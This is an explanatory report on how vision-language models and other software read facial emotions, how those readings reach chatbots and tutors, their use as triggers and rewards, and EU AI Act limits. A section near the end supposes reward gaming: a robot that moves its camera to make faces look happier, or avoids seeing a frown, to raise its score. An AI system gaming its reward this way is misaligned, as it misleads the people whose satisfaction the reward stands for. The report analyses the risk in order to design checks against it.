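The method is harder to use in a product because it needs access to token probabilities and a set of expert-rated faces for the conversion. Without the conversion, the advantage over written ratings shrank from 0.128 to 0.021. The method also helped little when models had to choose one of six labels for 2,052 real photographs of posed expressions. Average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and two of the eleven models got worse.

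All the faces were clear portraits, so the study doesn't show whether probabilities are more reliable than labels when the view is poor. The probabilities could at least reveal a change before the label switches.

### Asking again about the same picture

A model can give different answers to the same question because software often draws each token at random, according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

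If a reading is a score, the earlier error model needs one more term for this variation:

reading from call *k* on frame *t* = *r* + *b*(*c*) + *nₜ* + *sₖ*

Here *sₖ* is the variation that random sampling adds to call *k*. Averaging many calls on one frame reduces only this term. The bias *b*(*c*) and the frame's own noise *nₜ* remain, because every call uses the same pixels. Making one call on each of 25 different frames would cost about as much as making 25 calls on one frame, and would reduce both kinds of noise.

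Hallmen and colleagues averaged 16 sampled replies for each portrait. This raised agreement with the experts by 0.086 over a single sampled reply, but agreement was no better than with the written scores they had already obtained, mostly without random sampling. It was also 0.129 lower than with the scores based on probabilities.

Azari and colleagues had the model rate every listed label from 0 to 3. They compared the ratings from one reply, generated without random sampling, with the average ratings from 25 sampled replies. The table shows the percentage of clips on which the model's highest-rated label matched the viewers', for the 300 clips on which viewers disagreed most and the 300 on which they disagreed least.

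| Model | Disputed clips, one reply | Disputed clips, 25 replies | Clear clips, one reply | Clear clips, 25 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 39 | 60 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 | 40 | 59 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 20 | 37 | 52 | 48 |
| InternVL3-8B | 25 | 27 | 45 | 42 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 12 | 14 | 30 | 40 |

Averaging replies helped every model on the disputed clips but only one model on the clear clips. Part of the gain may come from finer scores, because a single reply with four possible ratings often leaves labels tied.

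A disputed expression is a different problem from a poor view. Suppose that, for a dark picture of a smile, the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.7 and "happy" a probability of 0.3. One sampled answer is right 30% of the time, the majority of three is right 22% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 2%. Sampling more answers then makes the wrong answer more consistent, as averaging over frames does.

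Repeated calls sometimes hardly vary. *Lightweight audio-visual sentiment analysis with dynamic mouth-state modeling and multimodal LLM benchmarking* describes submitting each prompt three times and taking the majority answer. One setting used a temperature of zero. The other used a temperature of 1 but sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 7% of the probability. With so few possible answers, usually only one token would qualify, so the three votes would have been nearly identical.

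Sending several frames in one call gives the model new information, but Agarwal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of frames and then fell. Shuffling the frames had little effect, which suggests that the models made little use of how the expression changed.

### Controlled light and pose in 2024

An older experiment varied lighting and head angle separately. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested CLIP on its own, without a language model to write answers. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers, **i** and **t**, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

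similarity = (**i** · **t**) ÷ (length of **i** × length of **t**)

The researchers used 18,000 synthetic faces in which age, smiling, lighting or pose changed while the other features stayed the same. They measured social impressions, not emotions. They calculated friendliness as each face's similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" minus its similarity to "a photo of a person".

Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. But lighting (correlation 0.93) and pose (0.79) tended to move the scores for positive and negative traits in the same direction. The researchers concluded that light and angle mainly affected how well CLIP could read a face, whereas a smile made the impression more positive.

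If the scores for "friendly" and "unfriendly" rise by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same. But a system that reports friendliness whenever one score passes a fixed threshold could change its answer. The study covers one version of CLIP, and its results may not apply to emotion labels or to models that generate their answers as text.

### Tests of newer models

We found no 2026 test of a current vision-language model on the same expressions at several face sizes, light levels or viewing angles. Such a test could start with the altered photographs from Yang and colleagues' benchmark and add shrunken and turned faces. Recording each label's probability would reveal any drift towards "neutral" before the label changed.

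*Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues), the closest 2026 test, used degraded faces in video. It tested seven models on clips with different parts of the information missing. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Picture and sound intact | Facial detail degraded | Face severely degraded | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.1 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
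| Qwen3.5-plus | 48.1 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

The columns appear to contain different clips, so Gemini may have done better with degraded faces because those clips were easier. The models could also use voices, posture and surroundings, so a correct answer doesn't mean that they read the face. On clips with degraded facial detail and no sound, Gemini's accuracy was 38.0% and Qwen's was 35.6%.

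Asking a model how well it can cope with a poor picture is an unreliable quality check. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own accuracy with their results on degraded images of things such as text and charts. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would make them less accurate. But for nearly every model, the other models' average drop in accuracy was a better guide to its actual drop than its own prediction. Measuring the face's size, brightness and angle before sending the picture avoids relying on the model's estimate.

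## What happens when a language model is given the reading

When separate software reads the face, the language model writes its reply from the user's message and a description of the face in words or numbers. Unlike a vision-language model, it has no picture to check the description against.

### From FaceReader to a line in the prompt

Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Prompting*, describe a chatbot of this kind. The user types messages to DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, while a camera films their face. FaceReader 9.1 analyses the video, and the reading reaches the model in four steps:

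1. FaceReader scores the intensity of each emotion in each frame, along with valence and arousal.
2. Once a second, a connecting program picks the emotion with the highest intensity and attaches the latest valence and arousal values.
3. When the user sends a message, the server takes the labels from a 3-second window and keeps the most frequent one. It averages valence and arousal only over the seconds that have this label.
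4. The server adds the result to the prompt as a line of text, such as "(Sadness, Intensity=0.6, Valence=-0.4, Arousal=0.3)".

Standing instructions tell the model to use energetic language when valence is 0.6 or higher, a calm and reassuring tone when it is −0.6 or lower, and a balanced tone when it is from −0.2 to 0.2. They don't cover other values, including the −0.4 in the example. If the user's words don't match their facial expression, the model should mention this gently and ask a question. In one scenario, a user describes a picture of poverty without naming a feeling, FaceReader reports sadness, and the model's reply mentions "a touch of melancholy".

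Stacchio and colleagues used a 3-second window because head movement, tracking errors and brief facial movements make single frames unstable. Earlier research on valence and arousal recommended windows of 1 to 3 seconds. In early trials, people tended to keep a neutral face while reading or typing, and their most informative expressions came around the time they finished a message. Stacchio and colleagues chose the longest recommended window to capture those expressions.

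In the team's speed tests, DeepSeek-R1 took 23 seconds on average to respond, so a remark about the user's face would usually describe an expression from more than 20 seconds earlier.

### What three votes leave out

At 30 frames per second, a 3-second window covers 90 frames, but the vote counts only about three labels. Suppose each second's label is independently sad with probability 0.5, neutral with probability 0.3 and happy with probability 0.2. At least two of the three labels are then "sad" in 50% of windows, which is no better than using a single label. In another 18% of windows, all three labels differ, so there is no majority.

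Stacchio and colleagues give no rule for ties. *The Emotional Spectrum of LLMs* (2024) describes a program that predicts an emotion ten times for a piece of text and breaks ties by selecting the emotion that entered its list first. With such a rule, the answer depends on list order, and the language model's input does not show that there was a tie.

Averaging valence only over the winning label also hides disagreement. If a face is labelled sad for two seconds with a valence of −0.65 and happy for the third with +0.70, the model receives "sadness" and −0.65, which calls for a reassuring tone. The average over all three seconds is −0.20, which calls for a balanced tone. Neither average shows that the person looked happy for a third of the window.

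When FaceReader's output for a frame is damaged, the connecting program skips that frame instead of "propagating uncertainty downstream". This keeps faulty data out of the prompt, but a label based on a few usable frames looks the same as one based on all 90.

### A trial with five colleagues

Before testing the chatbot on people, the team compared four language models on 21 turns from five invented conversations, with invented facial readings. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.94 for empathy but only 0.66 for following its instructions, and the other three scored lower on both. The instruction-following score covers tone and unwanted advice as well as correct use of valence and arousal, so it doesn't show how often the models misused the reading.

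Five members of the researchers' laboratory then looked at emotional pictures and talked to the chatbot about them for five minutes. They rated it competent and likeable, but their ratings of how calm and relaxed they felt were lower and more varied. No one used a version without facial readings, so the ratings can't show whether the readings helped. The team also didn't check whether FaceReader's labels were correct.

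Stacchio and colleagues defend the missing comparison by citing an earlier experiment in which a robot interviewed 18 people about past pain. Participants rated the robot as more empathic when it responded to their words and expressions than when it gave neutral acknowledgements. But the more responsive robot also said more, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading faces.

In one conversation with the chatbot, the user wrote about feeling tenderness while FaceReader reported anger with an intensity of 0.65. Stacchio and colleagues suspect that the user's brows had tightened out of empathy, which software often mistakes for aggression. The chatbot described the anger as "underlying emotional tension", and the researchers count this as a success because it didn't accuse the user of hostility. But the reply still made a claim about the user's feelings, though a milder one, based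 on a reading that was probably wrong.

The team suggests sending the model a histogram of emotions in future, to preserve brief changes that a single label hides.

### An avatar that always gets an emotion

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, present a talking avatar that uses a simpler method. About five times a second, software in the user's browser shrinks a webcam picture to 64 by 64 pixels and calculates probabilities for eight emotions. It passes the most probable emotion to GPT-4o-mini, the language model that writes the avatar's replies. The paper describes no averaging over time.

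Users click a button when they finish speaking, and the model then receives the "current" emotion. If this is the latest label, the reply depends on a single frame captured when the user may be looking for the button.

When the software finds no face, it analyses the whole frame. With the laptop camera used in earlier examples, this would shrink the image of a face at 1 m from 166 pixels wide to about 8. The eight probabilities always add up to 1, so one emotion usually scores highest, even if the picture shows an empty chair. Stacchio and colleagues' chatbot hides gaps in the readings, whereas TANDE fills them with labels that may have little to do with a face.

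Gedeus and colleagues tested three versions of the avatar with 36 people aged 18 to 25. While listening, one version stayed still, one nodded, and one nodded and said "mhm". Ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement didn't differ significantly between them. The researchers suggest that replies informed by the user's emotions may have mattered more than the avatar's listening behaviour. That is possible, but all three versions used the same facial readings, so the study can't show whether the readings improved the replies.

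### Describing movements instead of naming emotions

In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) give a language model descriptions of facial movements without saying what the movements mean. Their software estimates eight action units in every frame of a short video, subtracts each person's baseline, and turns each action unit's highest value into words. For example, an AU12 value of 1.7 becomes "moderately smiles".

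Because the result is a peak value, one noisy frame can decide it. To limit errors, the software sets all action units to zero in frames where the head turns more than 30 degrees to either side or nods outside −30 to +15 degrees. It does the same for action units hidden by a hand or another object. But zero also means that a facial feature isn't moving, so a face that the software couldn't read can look like a calm one.

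Feng and colleagues compared four versions of a tutor. One received only text, one received a random video frame, one received a written description of the facial movements, and one received the frame with the strongest overall movement. Five people judged which replies responded better to the student's expression. In the next table, a positive score means that the judges favoured the first version named in the column heading, and 1 would mean that they all preferred it every time.

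| Tutor model | Written movements or text only | Peak frame or random frame | Written movements or peak frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

Written descriptions of facial movements improved the replies of all three models without consistently making the explanations less clear. Whether words or a picture worked better depended on the model, but words required less input. The researchers roughly estimated that adding a small picture multiplied the amount of input per turn by 1.3 to 6.

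Part of the improvement may have come from the instructions. The two tutors that used action units were instructed never to ignore the student's expression, but the two comparison tutors were not. The tutor with a random frame therefore received a picture of a face with no instruction to respond to it.

The students weren't real either. GPT-5.1 played the student and chose clips of people imitating set expressions to match what the student supposedly felt. The experiment therefore measures how much a suitable expression can help a tutor, but not how much a misleading one can harm it.

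### A hypothetical user at the keyboard

Suppose someone is using a chatbot like Stacchio and colleagues' and types "Please move my appointment to Thursday" with their head bent 25 degrees towards the keyboard. They feel fine, but the tilt makes their brows look lower in the picture, and the classifier has learned to associate bowed heads with sadness. It scores sadness at 0.48, neutral at 0.41 and happiness at 0.11. Another classifier might interpret the same tilt as anger or happiness.

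The posture lasts for the whole window, so all three votes are for "sad" and averaging doesn't remove the error. The language model receives this reading alongside a matter-of-fact message. Following its instructions for a mismatch, it offers to move the appointment and adds that it senses some sadness.

The user bends over the keyboard again to type "No, I'm fine", and the next reading is also "sad", contradicting the user's answer. Averaging more readings wouldn't help, because the chatbot takes every reading while the user is typing. The conversation history also contains the model's earlier remark about sadness, which could make it more likely to ask again.

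The rule about mismatches is risky because a mismatch can have several causes. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, point out that conflicting signals don't always mean a person is hiding an emotion. People can have mixed feelings or express themselves in unusual ways, and the situation can explain the conflict. In the keyboard example, the cause is the head angle, but the message to the model doesn't include that angle.

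The label "sad" might be weak evidence that a person is sad, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 5% of people who send routine requests are sad, and the software labels 60% of the sad people as sad, along with 30% of the others because of their posture. Out of 1,000 people, 30 of the 50 sad ones and 285 of the other 950 get the label, so it is right 9.5% of the time. Treating the three matching votes as independent evidence would raise the estimated chance that the person is sad to about 30%. But all three votes come from the same posture, so the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

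### Do language models discount doubtful readings?

No published test seems to have measured how often a language model's replies follow emotion labels that are deliberately false or uncertain. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of information.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from three kinds of tool. When the errors were plausible, the models repeated false web-search results 68% of the time, false summaries by another language model 40% of the time, and false calculations 36% of the time. Of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation, only 4% included a warning.

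Another test is closer to the situation of a chatbot that depends on another program's account of a face. The models under test answered questions using a second language model's reports on long documents. They repeated false claims from these reports 95% of the time.

Yang, Song and colleagues also added reliability labels to false search results and instructed six models to consider them.

| Reliability label | False results repeated |
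|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |

Lowering the stated reliability from 0.95 to 0.10 reduced the models' use of false search results by only about 2 percentage points. Describing reliability as "low" or "high" made a slightly larger difference. If models treat facial readings the same way, adding a confidence score to "sad" would do little to prevent the remark in the keyboard example. But facial readings differ from search results, and a model might give more weight to the user's own words.

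An older test found a similar weakness. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions together with misleading evidence. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 85% to 83%.

Newer models can do much better when they have clear rules and costs. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the others did so in 57% to 82%. Telling the models the exact probabilities on a small set of scenarios corrected some mistakes but caused new ones.

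Chu and Huang also found that six of the seven models repeatedly paid for checks that cost more than they were worth. A chatbot could make the same mistake by asking users how they feel whenever a reading is doubtful. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the chatbot does, which it wouldn't if the user wants to move an appointment.

Training a model to respond to emotions could make false readings more harmful. In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a voice assistant to adapt its replies to valence and arousal values. When the target emotion changed, the wording of its replies changed much more than that of most other voice models (the similarity score was 0.22, compared with 0.65 for Qwen2.5-Omni). They trained it with correct values and sometimes with none, so it had no false values from which to learn when to ignore a reading.

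Researchers could test how a language model uses a facial reading by keeping the user's message the same and changing only the reading. The reading could be correct, false, random or missing, with high or low stated confidence. Counting how often the reply mentions an emotion would show how much the model relies on each kind of reading.

### What to put in the message

The next table shows what different messages would contain in the keyboard example, with invented values.

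| Information sent | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sad | Which emotion scored highest |
| Scores | Sad 0.48, neutral 0.41, happy 0.11 | Neutral came close |
| Frame agreement | Sad in 88 of 90 frames | The label was steady |
| Face size | 220 pixels wide | The face was large enough |
| Head angle | 25° forward | The posture may have caused the label |
| Explicit "no reading" | No reading: head too far forward | There is no emotion to respond to |

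Scores are more informative than a label, but the message has to state what they measure. FaceReader's intensity score describes how strong an expression looks, and a language model could easily misread "Intensity=0.6" as a 60% chance that the label is right.

Frame agreement helps to detect noise. If only 35 of 90 frames are labelled sad, the label is weak. But in the keyboard example, 88 of 90 frames agree because the head stays bent, so high agreement could make the model more likely to rely on a false label. Sending the head angle along with frame agreement is safer than sending agreement alone.

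Sympatheia condenses the scores into a single pair of valence and arousal values. It gives each emotion a fixed position on the two scales and weights the positions by their probabilities:

valence = Σ *pₖvₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the probability of emotion *k* and *vₖ* is its position on the valence scale. If sadness is at −0.7, neutral at 0 and happiness at +0.8, the keyboard reading becomes −0.25, whereas the label alone would give −0.7. The uncertainty makes the reading milder, which should lead to a less dramatic reply. But equal probabilities for sadness and happiness would give 0.05, close to the 0 of a clearly neutral face, so the individual scores are worth sending to the model too.

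Face size and head angle are useful only if the model can interpret them, and a general language model is unlikely to know how well a particular classifier handles a 25-degree tilt. The developer can measure this and add a plain warning, such as "this program often mistakes a bent head for sadness". The reliability-label results suggest that even a clear warning may have a limited effect, so the software should apply the strictest limits before the reading reaches the model.

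The model should also be told when a reading is withheld. When Sympatheia has no estimate, it leaves out the emotion line and relies on the user's voice, as it was trained to do. A text chatbot has no voice to rely on, and if the line is left out, an earlier "sad" could remain its latest information about the user's face. An explicit "no reading" replaces the old label and distinguishes a hidden face from a neutral one, which the zeros in the tutoring system don't.

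*EmoMM* (2026), a test of how models combine emotional signals, distinguishes missing signals from conflicting ones. In the keyboard example, sending "no reading" replaces a false conflict between words and face with a missing signal, so the model can respond to the words alone. This may be better than sending a doubtful label. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that models with persistently misleading tools can do worse than models that get no information from tools.

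The developer can also limit what the model does with a reading. If the model may use it to soften its tone but not to comment on the user's feelings, a false reading of "sad" would only make the reply about the appointment a little gentler. However, the chatbot would also no longer ask about real sadness that shows only in the face, and asking about it was one of Stacchio and colleagues' main aims.

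## What happens when the reading triggers an action or serves as a reward

A car could slow down when it reads a passenger's expression as fear. A robot could treat a smile as a reward, a score that changes what it does later, and repeat whatever made the person smile. A chatbot can weigh a doubtful reading against the user's words, but these systems may have no other evidence of how the person feels.

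### Alarms for rare states

Suppose a program watches for a state that is present in 2% of the moments it checks. It raises an alarm in 80% of those moments (its sensitivity) and in 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are correct:

share correct = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is how common the state is, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. If the light changes and the false-alarm rate doubles to 20%, that share falls to about 8%, even though *p* and *s* stay the same. At one check a minute, false alarms would rise from about six an hour to twelve.

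The next table gives the number of alarms in 1,000 checks.

| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original light | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Light that doubles false alarms | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Original light, perfect sensitivity | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Two alarms in a row needed, independent errors | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Two alarms in a row needed, half of false alarms from a lasting cause | 13 | 52 | 20% |

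Even perfect sensitivity would barely help, because nearly all the alarms come from the 980 moments when the state is absent. Waiting for a second alarm before acting helps a lot if the errors are independent. As with averaging, it helps much less if whatever caused the first error is still present.

Acting on every alarm does more good than harm only if the benefit of a correct action is more than about 6 times the harm of a false one (98 ÷ 16). After the light changes, the benefit must be about 12 times the harm. On such evidence, a car could reasonably ask a passenger whether to slow down, but it shouldn't brake hard on a motorway.

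### A test in a driving simulator

A sensitivity of 80% may be far too optimistic for fear. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced a real drive. The simulated car took a right-hand bend and braked for a stop sign, in a calm or more abrupt ("dynamic") style, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Participants experienced each of the four combinations twice.

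Throughout the drive, they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. Electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and therefore with arousal. A webcam above the screen filmed their faces at 640 by 480 pixels, with the screen as the only light.

The knob ratings confirmed that the drive made people uncomfortable. The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort when the driving style was dynamic but made no difference when it was calm. The researchers analysed the faces of 24 of the 32 participants, and only in the dynamic condition with the pedestrian, where discomfort was greatest and any reaction should have been easiest to find. They used DDAMFN++, a network that had performed well on internet photographs.

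The network labelled the face neutral throughout both drives for 15 of the 24 people. Of the nine who reacted, eight showed happiness and four showed surprise. Fear was never the dominant emotion, so a car set to respond only when "fear" was the top label would never have responded. Summed over all frames, the confidence scores were 92.0% neutral, 3.1% happy, 2.3% sad, 0.8% surprise and 0.2% fear, and the rest was disgust and anger.

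Repetition weakened the facial reactions further. Only one participant reacted as strongly the second time, while the knob ratings stayed fairly consistent. A trigger tuned on people's first ride might therefore miss their discomfort on later ones.

The researchers also trained a network to predict the comfort ratings from other measurements. In the table, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 1 point in the middle of the scale and within 2 points at the ends.

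| Input | Average error | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | 1.33 points | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 points | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 points | 65.1% |

Van Elburg and colleagues conclude that skin conductance is a more reliable indicator than the face. It carried some information about individual passengers. For people left out of training, predictions from skin conductance alone correlated positively with the ratings in all 14 cases, and significantly in 11. Adding it to vehicle motion improved the predictions very little, but the comparison favored motion because everyone took the same simulated drives and the network could learn how people usually rated them.

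### No expression, or no reading of it

A label of "neutral" can mean that the software missed an expression or that there was none to find. The driving study also tested a network called PAtt-lite, which labelled every simulator frame neutral. The researchers then recorded themselves making very expressive faces, and PAtt-lite labelled those neutral too.

DDAMFN++ seems to have done better. The researchers compared its output with each participant's video and comfort ratings, and found that it matched the visible expressions and missed no apparent reaction. Most of its neutral labels therefore probably reflect neutral faces. But the check was informal, and people watching a video can miss slight movements that a trained FACS coder would record.

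Poor viewing conditions still affected the study. It excluded eight participants, some because the software couldn't read their expressions reliably, for reasons that included glasses, looking down and skin tone. Among the others, eye-tracking glasses, bent heads and screen reflections sometimes obscured the face. The camera was also often above eye level, which can make the lip corners appear raised. That alone is unlikely to explain the happy readings, because a fixed camera would have raised the score throughout the drive, and most of these readings came after the pedestrian had crossed. The researchers suggest that the drivers felt relieved.

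If only nine in 24 people react visibly, even a perfect reader of facial expressions can detect a reaction in at most 38% of people. At that sensitivity, the share of alarms that are correct in the earlier example would fall from 14% to 7%.

Van Elburg and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar results. In one, software classified 97.8% of 31,859 images of passengers in a simulator, so it rarely failed to find a face. It labelled 94.3% of the images neutral and none fearful. In the other study, eight people watched driving videos, and its software never detected fear either. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so a real near-miss might produce more visible fear.

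### How a facial reaction becomes a reward

Eight people looked happy around the most uncomfortable part of the ride. A car that treated smiles as approval could therefore learn to brake late for pedestrians. It could also learn this from misread faces, because software can classify a face as happy when the label is another emotion, as AFFDEX did for 85 clips.

In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method inspired by clicker training for animals, in which a person gives feedback by pressing buttons. People press often at first and then rarely, which is one reason researchers became interested in facial expressions as feedback.

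In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 people train an agent to play a version of the video game *Super Mario*. A network then learned to predict positive and negative feedback from the trainers' faces. Its predictions were more accurate when the researchers had told trainers to use their facial expressions. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone. Trainers who follow such an instruction are signalling on purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about expressions people make without thinking.

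Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied less deliberate reactions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their 17 participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the score. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

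The method first learns what reactions to good and bad events look like:

1. OpenFace 2 measures action units and head position in each video frame.
2. The program subtracts a running average from the head position and looks for regular movements, such as nods and shakes.
3. It combines neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement.
4. A network takes a window of these values from before and after an event, and estimates the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.

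The window extends past the event because people may react late, and this delays the reward. No step labels the expression with an emotion. A smile can express satisfaction or frustration, and the network learns which reward smiles tend to accompany instead of treating them all as approval. But the network still depends on OpenFace's action-unit scores, so a poor view of the face can cause errors.

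In the next stage, the taxi doesn't know what each object is worth. It starts with six equally likely ways to match three values to three objects, and updates them after each reaction:

new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the event's value given the reaction

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the observer's face suggests a value of −5 with probability 0.5, −1 with probability 0.3 and +6 with probability 0.2. The probability the taxi assigns to parked cars being the worst object rises from 33% to 50%, and a second, independent reaction of the same kind raises it to 66%. It would rise just as much if a shadow made the face look displeased both times.

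Even people had difficulty reading the signal. Six of the researchers watched the recordings next to a version of the game with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the objects by value. On average they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and only one did significantly better than chance. The trained network also did better than chance on recordings it hadn't seen.

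In live tests with ten new observers, the taxi outperformed one that acted at random in nine sessions. In seven, it came to favour values that lead to the best behaviour. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. They also applied the network to reactions to a robot arm sorting rubbish. Averaged over participants, the scores ranked eight of the arm's movement sequences well, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 0 is chance. The observers sat in an isolated room and gave the agent their full attention, so a household robot would probably have to learn from fewer reactions, many of them to something other than the robot.

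Recent work with facial rewards is hard to find. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned significantly better than one given only occasional rewards, and about as well as one given detailed, hand-designed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) also uses brain signals, and cites EMPATHIC.

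### What noise and bias do to learning

A robot might have two ways to hand over a cup. People like method A slightly better, and in good conditions it gets an average happiness score of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for method B. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.30 and the readings are independent, the robot needs about 72 tries of each method to identify the better one with 98% reliability. If the standard deviation doubles, it needs about 288, because the number of tries rises with the square of the standard deviation.

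A bias can change which method the robot learns to prefer. The average score for an action *a* approaches

learned value = *r*(*a*) + *b*(*c*(*a*))

where *r*(*a*) is the reading in reference conditions, *c*(*a*) the viewing conditions that the action produces, and *b* the resulting bias. Suppose method A puts the robot where a window behind the person darkens the face, which lowers the score by 0.15. Method A now averages 0.45, and B looks better. After 72 tries of each, the robot would prefer B 84% of the time, and after 1,000 almost always.

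A bias shared by both methods would cancel out in a comparison between them, but it still matters when the robot can decide how long an interaction lasts. If a conversation should earn a reward of +0.05 per second and dim light lowers this to −0.10, the robot can increase its total reward by leaving.

### A robot that can move its camera

A robot with a movable camera could raise its score by moving the camera, without pleasing anyone. If the camera is 60 cm in front of a face and rises to 35 cm above eye level, it views the face from above at about 30 degrees, which is enough to make the lip corners appear to rise as much as in the smile used earlier. Trial and error would favour whichever position scored highest, so this could happen without the robot understanding the effect.

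The robot can also raise its reward by avoiding a reading. If a frown scores −0.4 and an undetected face scores 0, the robot gains 0.4 by moving to where it can't detect the frowning face.

So far this problem has been inferred but not observed. None of the facial-reward experiments described above could have revealed it, because their agents had no control over the camera. A direct test would let a robot choose its viewing position while a second, fixed camera recorded the same face. If the score from the robot's camera rose and the score from the fixed camera didn't, the robot would have learned to raise its score by changing its view of the face.

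A designer can take rewards only from a fixed camera or a standard position, and treat a missing reading as no information instead of as zero. Occasionally asking people whether they are satisfied gives an independent check on the readings. It can also reveal when a robot earns genuine smiles without doing its job, which better readings wouldn't prevent.

People can also influence a reading deliberately. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a system adapts to their reactions could change those reactions to manipulate it. In their example, a hospital robot must move through busy corridors without disturbing people, and one person's manipulation could harm everyone else.

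Whoever controls a room's lighting and camera position can affect the readings, even unintentionally. For example, a shop that moves its camera during a refit could record higher happiness scores the next day, even if customers' expressions haven't changed. Storing the camera position and light level with each reading would help explain such a jump. The same information is needed to compare sites.

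### EU limits at work and in education

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some of these uses however well the software works. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left it unchanged.

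The Act's introductory text cites "limited reliability" as one reason for the ban. It lists this among the main shortcomings of emotion recognition, along with differences in expression between cultures, between situations and in the same person over time. It also cites the unequal power between employers and staff and between schools and students.

The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it doesn't cover a system that detects tired drivers. Nor does it cover detecting an obvious smile or frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which software may report that a job candidate is smiling but not conclude that the candidate is happy.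 The guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition for staff training if the results don't affect the employment relationship, although the Act contains no such exception.

A school's tutoring program that adapts to a student's apparent frustration would normally fall under the ban. Replacing the word "frustrated" in its prompt with a description of lowered brows probably wouldn't avoid the ban if the program still used the brows to infer a feeling. The ban is harder to apply to a factory robot that learns from workers' faces. A method like EMPATHIC's outputs a reward rather than an emotion, but the Act lists satisfaction as an emotion, and a regulator could reasonably see a reward based on approving looks as an inference of satisfaction.

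The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace does not cover a private car that reads its passengers' emotions. But emotion recognition that the Act permits still counts as high-risk, and its operators must tell people about it, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law. The duty to tell people has applied since 2 August 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The main high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027. For most systems already in use by then, they apply only if the design later changes significantly.

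Those requirements include testing that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against measures and thresholds set in advance. If a reading triggers an action in a car, a reasonable test would cover night driving, glasses and turned heads, and report false alarms separately for each condition. A company that breaks the ban on using these systems at work or in education can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.
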